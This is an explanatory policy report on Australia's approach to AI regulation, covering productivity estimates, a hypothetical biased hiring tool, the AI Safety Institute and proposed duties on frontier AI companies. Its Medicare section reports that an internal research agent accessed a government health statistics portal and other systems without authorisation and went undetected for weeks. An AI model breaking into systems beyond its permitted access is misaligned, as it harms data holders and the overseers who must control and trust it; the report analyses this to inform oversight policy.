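The Productivity Commission estimated that AI could add about $116 billion to Australia's gross domestic product over a decade. It began with a cautious American estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to improve 4.6 per cent of economic activity by 11.5 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.53 per cent in multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

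Acemoglu had assumed that AI could help with 20 per cent of tasks but would be worth using for only 23 per cent of those. The commission thought both numbers were too low, but it changed only the second, raising it to 70 per cent because computing costs were falling fast and firms could buy ready-made systems. That brought the share of the economy affected to 14 per cent.

It kept Acemoglu's assumption that AI saves 21.5 per cent of the labour in a task, but assumed that in half of cases AI would also save equipment and office space. This gave an average improvement of 16.4 per cent. Improving 14 per cent of the economy by 16.4 per cent is a gain of 2.3 per cent. Dividing that by labour's share of national income, 53 per cent, gives a 4.3 per cent rise in labour productivity. That is about $116 billion, or $4,400 a person, when applied to 2023–24 GDP of $2.67 trillion.

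The result depends heavily on these assumptions. With a productivity gain of 0.5 per cent, close to Acemoglu's figure, the benefit would be $26 billion. The benefit could also be much larger, because most of the evidence on time saved came from older AI models.

The $116 billion is an estimate of what Australia could gain from AI, not of what the guardrails would have cost. The commission acknowledged that it could not estimate the effect of AI reforms directly. The guardrails could have cost $116 billion only if they had eliminated the whole gain. If they had reduced adoption by a tenth, the same arithmetic would give a loss of about $12 billion, and if they had increased trust and adoption, as Husic's department expected, it would give a gain. The Coalition senators cited a forecast that AI could contribute up to $115 billion a year as a reason to minimise red tape, but that forecast does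 not measure the cost of the guardrails either.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applications, and the software marks down anyone with a long gap in their work history. Many of these people are women who took time off to raise children. The company rejects one of these women.

Under the 2024 proposal, this software would have been high-risk. Before anyone used it, the developer would have had to check its training data, test it and show that it complied with the guardrails. The company would have had to train staff to oversee the software, tell applicants that it was using AI to help make decisions, and set up a complaints process. Good testing might have exposed the problem before the company rejected anyone, but the developer might have assessed its own compliance.

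If software rejects a woman's job application, existing law lets her bring a claim afterwards. Discrimination law applies whether a manager or a computer program rejected her, and a rule that looks neutral can still be unlawful if it unreasonably disadvantages women. The Fair Work Act also forbids employers to refuse someone a job because of their sex or family responsibilities. If she alleges this, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. The employer might argue that it followed the software's score, and with so few test cases it is hard to predict whether a court would accept that.

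Her bigger problem is finding out that she has a claim. The new disclosures in privacy policies will not tell her why the software marked her down, and most businesses with a turnover below $3 million are exempt from the Privacy Act. Workplace law requires employers to consult employees about major changes, but that does not help an applicant who was never hired. Unions told the Productivity Commission that these rules are too weak even for employees when the change involves AI, but employer groups disagreed.

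Testing and records do not guarantee a fair decision, but they produce the evidence that the applicant in this example needs. The commission overlooks this when it complains that the guardrails regulate processes.

Supporters of existing law have a partial answer that needs no AI Act. Parliament could enact the right to an explanation that the Privacy Act review proposed. If that right covered private employers, the woman could learn why the company had rejected her, though it would not prevent the software from rejecting her.

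### Voluntary guidance and the abandoned advisory body

The government relies partly on advice to prevent harm. In October 2025 its National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt AI, published the Guidance for AI Adoption. The guidance condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six practices: deciding who is accountable, understanding impacts, managing risks, sharing information, testing and monitoring, and keeping humans in control. When a journalist asked about dropping the mandatory guardrails, Ayres pointed to the centre's voluntary ones and predicted a "significant improvement" in how businesses understood their responsibilities.

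The guidance probably helps careful businesses that lack expertise, but careless ones can ignore it. Digital Rights Watch said in its *Media Release* (2025) that the plan showed a lack of desire to regulate big technology companies' systems "before they harm people". Shoebridge dismissed the plan's reliance on current law as "glib assurances", according to the Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*.

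The government also gave up a source of outside advice on where the gaps were. The 2024–25 budget had set aside $21.6 million for the National AI Centre and a new AI advisory body with members from civil society, industry and universities. Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reported that the department, in answers to questions from a Senate estimates hearing on government spending, confirmed it would not establish the body.

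By then officials had spent 15 months and nearly $200,000 narrowing almost 300 applicants to a shortlist of 12. According to Information Age's *Govt spent 200k on AI group before axing it*, the government later told officials to blame the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI". Speaking for the Coalition, Hawke (2025) complained in *Labor Silences Business and Panders to Unions on AI* that businesses had lost their say on AI policy.

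The government created the AI Safety Institute instead of a part-time panel of independent advisers. The institute can test models, which a part-time panel could not. But it is part of Ayres's department, and a minister who relies on existing law has an interest in hearing that it is working. Independent advisers would have found it easier to tell him if it was not.

### The 2026 safety priorities

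On 20 July 2026 six ministers announced how they would strengthen the law. Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, listed five areas of work:

- a digital duty of care, requiring AI companies to design their services for safety and deal with potential harm in advance
- a second round of privacy reform
- AI safety at work, through a forum of government, employers and unions
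- consumer law, including prices that retailers set by tracking their customers, and AI agents that shop on people's behalf
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

The law firm Baker McKenzie read the list and a speech the Prime Minister had given five days earlier as a sign that AI-specific regulation was "back on the horizon". On its own, the list is closer to the National AI Plan than this reading suggests, because most of it concerns general laws that also apply to AI.

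Parliament passed the duty of care into law on 25 November 2026, and companies that fail to prevent foreseeable harm could face fines in the billions of dollars. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that platforms must assess their risks in writing every year, reduce the risks from harmful content and give users under 18 extra protection. The law covers AI chatbots as well as social media, games and apps, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. The lower house had also voted to protect children from chatbots that simulate intimacy and encourage emotional dependence. The other four priorities were less advanced in July, when ministers were still consulting, examining options or developing proposals.

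The new law is the best evidence so far that the government can prevent harm without an AI Act. It applies before anyone is hurt, and it covers chatbots because they are online services, whatever technology they run on. It also supports the critics' main point, since Parliament would not have needed it if the older laws had been enough. The law deals with harmful material and conduct online, so it does not help the rejected job applicant.

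## The case for legal duties on frontier AI companies

On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Australia would set up an AI safety regulator and impose legal duties on frontier AI companies. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026), the rules would apply to every such company that wants to operate in Australia. Most other uses of AI would stay under existing law.

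Like an AI Act, this approach puts duties on developers before anyone is hurt. But it covers only a few very large companies, so ordinary employers do not have to work out whether their rostering software is high-risk.

### The AI Safety Institute

The government began with an advisory body, the AI Safety Institute, which it announced on 25 November 2025. The institute started work on 2 June 2026 under Kate Conroy, within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department said the institute would monitor and test new AI capabilities, share what it learned, and give regulators independent advice on holding AI companies to Australian law. The institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model or answer questions.

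Michael Noetel, a researcher at the University of Queensland, called the institute "an excellent move" in Information Age's *Australia to establish AI safety institute*, but said its staff would have to negotiate with AI companies for access. He also thought its leader should have credibility in Silicon Valley and concentrate on frontier models, because other parts of government were already working on current risks and business adoption of AI. Negotiation works while companies want the institute's goodwill, but a company that expects a bad result can decline the test.

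### The July speech and the Australian Standards for AI

In a speech on 15 July 2026, Albanese called AI "a bigger challenge and a bigger opportunity than social media" (Matulionyte 2026, *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?*). He announced an Office of AI in his own department. The office would draft binding Australian Standards for AI, and the government would introduce legislation in early 2027 (Information Age, *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*).

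Computer Weekly reported that the standards would require companies building large data centres to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, and use energy and water as efficiently as possible. AI companies would also have to compensate Australian creators. At first the standards had little to do with dangerous models. On both data centres and creators' compensation, the speech offered the 2024 Senate committee more than the government's formal response in April, which proposed voluntary principles for data centres and further study of licensing.

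The law firm White & Case concluded in its *Australian AI Update* that the government now believed AI "requires purpose-built regulation". That was a real change for ministers who had relied on existing law in December, but rules on electricity and copyright do not stop a model from causing harm. In the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*, Ayres presented the standards mainly as a way to get AI investment "on Australia's terms".

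Shoebridge complained to SBS that the new office would have no statutory powers and that Albanese had offered only "a single door in his office". Lizzie O'Shea, who chairs Digital Rights Watch, supported the office but feared that fast approvals for data centres would take electricity, water and building capacity from everyone else. Shoebridge was right about the office, but the regulator that Albanese promised four months later partly addresses his complaint.

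Binding rules might also drive investors away. Albanese argued that they would attract investors, who would get clearer rules, faster approvals and a simpler way to show that they complied. This is plausible for data centres, where a company pays more for power but saves time. It is less convincing for the safety duties he announced in November, which bring companies no comparable benefit. However, those duties would apply to any company that sells its models in Australia, wherever it built its data centres, so they would give it little reason to build elsewhere.

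### The Medicare incident

The government turned its attention to the models themselves after an incident at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent that lacked a public model's usual safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra) it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

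Medicare manages health data for more than 27 million people, which helps explain the widespread shock described in VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026). But OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, and Albanese called the direct implications "minor". The agent had also reached three other systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

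Albanese was angrier about the delay. He raised the incident in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure, as reported by Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. In late November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, a former member of the 2024 Senate committee. They show where the three months went:

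- For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- For at least another 29 days, OpenAI knew and did not tell Australia.
- For nine more days after OpenAI's email of 10 September, the news did not reach the Prime Minister's office or the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the message almost 36 hours later.

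A duty to report incidents quickly would have shortened only the 29-day delay. OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents better to shorten the first and longest delay, and the government was responsible for the last one.

### What each approach would have required

The 2024 guardrails would have covered this model, because they applied to all general-purpose models. OpenAI would have had to manage its risks and test it for dangerous capabilities, and perhaps tell the government about the training run. But the department designed the guardrails mainly for models that were about to be released. A developer would have had to prove compliance before anyone deployed the system, and OpenAI had not released this one. Deployers would also have had to report incidents to the developer, but OpenAI was both, so this rule would not have required it to tell anyone else. An AI Act on those lines might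 have made the incident less likely, but Australia might still not have learned of it until September.

Existing law did not do much better. Hacking is a crime, but such offences generally depend on what a person intended or knew, and OpenAI said the incident was unintentional. The Privacy Act's duty to report data breaches concerns personal information, and there is no sign that the agent obtained any. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution, but Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese did not answer directly when asked if OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

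This is close to the proof of a gap that the Productivity Commission wanted before Parliament made new law. Under the commission's method, though, the first remedy would be to amend the criminal law so that it clearly covered AI agents. The incident alone does not show that Australia also needs a regulator. The better argument for a regulator is that it could have checked OpenAI's monitoring beforehand, while a prosecution comes after the event.

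The government listed six duties for frontier AI companies. Albanese also avoided saying whether the June incident would have breached them, but their likely effect is fairly clear:

| Duty | Likely effect on the June incident |
|---|---|
| 1. Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | OpenAI would have had to restrict and monitor its internal agents as well as its public products |
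| 2. Identify and manage serious risks from its models | OpenAI would have had to plan for an agent that breaks into websites while doing research |
| 3. Notify the Australian government rapidly of incidents | The government would have heard in August |
| 4. Allow independent evaluation of its models | Testers might have found the behaviour first, if they had access to unreleased models |
| 5. Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Outsiders could have compared OpenAI's conduct with its own rules |
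| 6. Respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes | Little in June, but OpenAI would have to follow any rules that the government tightened afterwards |

The first duty matters most here because it applies during development. Agents can now do damage before a company sells them, and a law that applies only from release comes too late to prevent this. The new plan is better than the 2024 proposal on this kind of risk.

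### What the government has decided

On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began a rapid review of the incident with the national cyber security agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* cover how AI companies should report incidents, whether current offences and penalties are strong enough to deter them, how agencies share information, and how to protect government networks.

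The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November but did not release the report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". Nobody outside government can check that, and Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered, helped conduct the review.

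Accepting all 18 recommendations also commits the government to less than it seems, because some of them only ask officials to consider a change. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review sets no reporting rule or start date. The firmer promises came from the ministers themselves:

| Promised | Only under consideration |
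|---|---|
| A bill in 2027 with mandatory safety and security protections | A fixed time limit for reporting incidents, including "misaligned behaviour", where a model acts against its developer's intentions |
| A regulator that can impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach their security and safety duties, refuse independent checks or fail to report quickly | Legal protection for developers and others who report incidents and near misses |
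| Independent assessments of models by the AI Safety Institute | Criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation |
| | A new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model |

The six promised duties are not final. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting describes them as obligations the government "would consider". At the start of December the government still planned to legislate in 2027, so none of the duties is binding yet. The bill will have to define "rapidly", set the size of the penalties and specify which companies count as frontier developers.

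As Information Age describes it, the "failure to prevent" offence would apply to a company whose model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. A prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone wanted the agent to break in, only that the company was careless. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

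The outcome of a prosecution would depend largely on what counts as a reasonable step. OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet in ways it should not, and a prosecutor could argue that a careful company would have had this in June. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wanted the law to go further and make the people in charge of AI companies criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". The offence as described applies to the company, so Parliament would have to extend it to executives to satisfy Walsh.

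This offence is in tension with the protection for people who report incidents. OpenAI found the June incident by searching its own records, and a company that fears prosecution has less reason to search. The reviewers suggested Australia's existing "Limited Use" protections as a model. These restrict what government can do with information that companies share about cyber attacks. Parliament could protect the report while allowing a prosecution based on other evidence, but that may not reassure companies much.

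### The 2026 joint committee

While officials conducted the review, the 2026 joint committee was looking into the incident too. On 12 October it wrote to Albanese with early advice, which Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarised. The committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Companies would have to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. It also called for an urgent check of the protections on government data, a review of copyright settings and a permanent parliamentary inquiry into AI.

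Placing experts inside companies goes well beyond the government's fourth duty. Under that duty, a company must allow evaluation but might control when and how it happens. An expert inside OpenAI could have learned of the incident in August without waiting for the company to decide whether to report it. The danger is that such experts come to depend on the company for information and on good relations with it.

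The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the inquiry's letter. One senator was worried about interference, which would matter because the committee was advising on the government's failures as well as OpenAI's.

The committee's final report in late November covered matters ranging from a new safety regulator to payments for copyright holders, according to Dynamic Business. Albanese had already promised a regulator. Technology executives quoted in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* called the recommendations a solid start, provided the government acted on them. One executive, Charlie Farah of the software company Qlik, welcomed the committee's attention to how organisations manage their data.

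### Can Australia enforce the duties?

The leading developers are foreign, and Australia is a small part of their market. The government's answer is to make the duties a condition of operating in the country. That gives it some power over a company like OpenAI, which has Australian customers to lose. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the joint committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. This is encouraging, but reporting is probably one of the easier duties to meet. We can't infer from Kwon's support for it how OpenAI would react if an Australian regulator asked to test an unreleased model.

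The condition has no force against a developer that does no business in Australia. Its agents could still reach Australian websites, as OpenAI's did, and Australians could still download its models if it published them. The joint committee's idea was to tie early access to training in Australia, but a company could avoid this by training somewhere else. Australia needs other governments to adopt similar rules to cover these cases. The review's terms of reference mention work towards common international standards for reporting safety incidents, which would help with reporting but not with the other five duties.

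Finding skilled staff may be a harder problem than jurisdiction. The regulator would rely on the AI Safety Institute to assess models, so weak testing would leave it with little evidence for imposing penalties. The government set the institute's budget, about $7.5 million a year for its first four years, when the institute's job was to advise. Noetel had said that the institute would need to attract and keep talented people. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to define the skills required to test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive asked where the plan accounted for people with those skills.

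A duty to allow evaluation achieves little if the government has nobody able to carry one out. The government could start with duties that need fewer specialists, such as reporting incidents and publishing safety frameworks, and add compulsory testing as the institute grows. That would be slower, but it would avoid approving models that nobody had examined properly.

### What the duties leave out

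The new duties would do little about many of the harms that led the 2024 Senate committee to ask for an AI Act. In the example of the rejected job applicant, none of the six duties would apply if the company used a simple scoring program, because no frontier developer would be involved. If the software ran on a frontier model, the second duty would cover only "serious risks", by which ministers probably do not mean a biased score on one application. She would still have to rely on existing law.

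Defenders of the plan can reply that the government is dealing with such cases separately, through privacy reform and the other consumer safety priorities. That is a fair answer if those reforms happen. But the Medicare incident has given ministers a more dramatic problem to work on, even though unfair decisions by ordinary software are probably far more common than agents breaking into government websites.

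The boundary could also go out of date. As computing gets cheaper and methods spread, smaller companies may soon offer models with abilities that only the largest developers' models have today. If Parliament defines a frontier company by the computing power it uses, a small developer could build a dangerous agent without being subject to any of the duties. A definition based on what a model can do would last longer, but someone would have to test the model to know whether the law applied to it.
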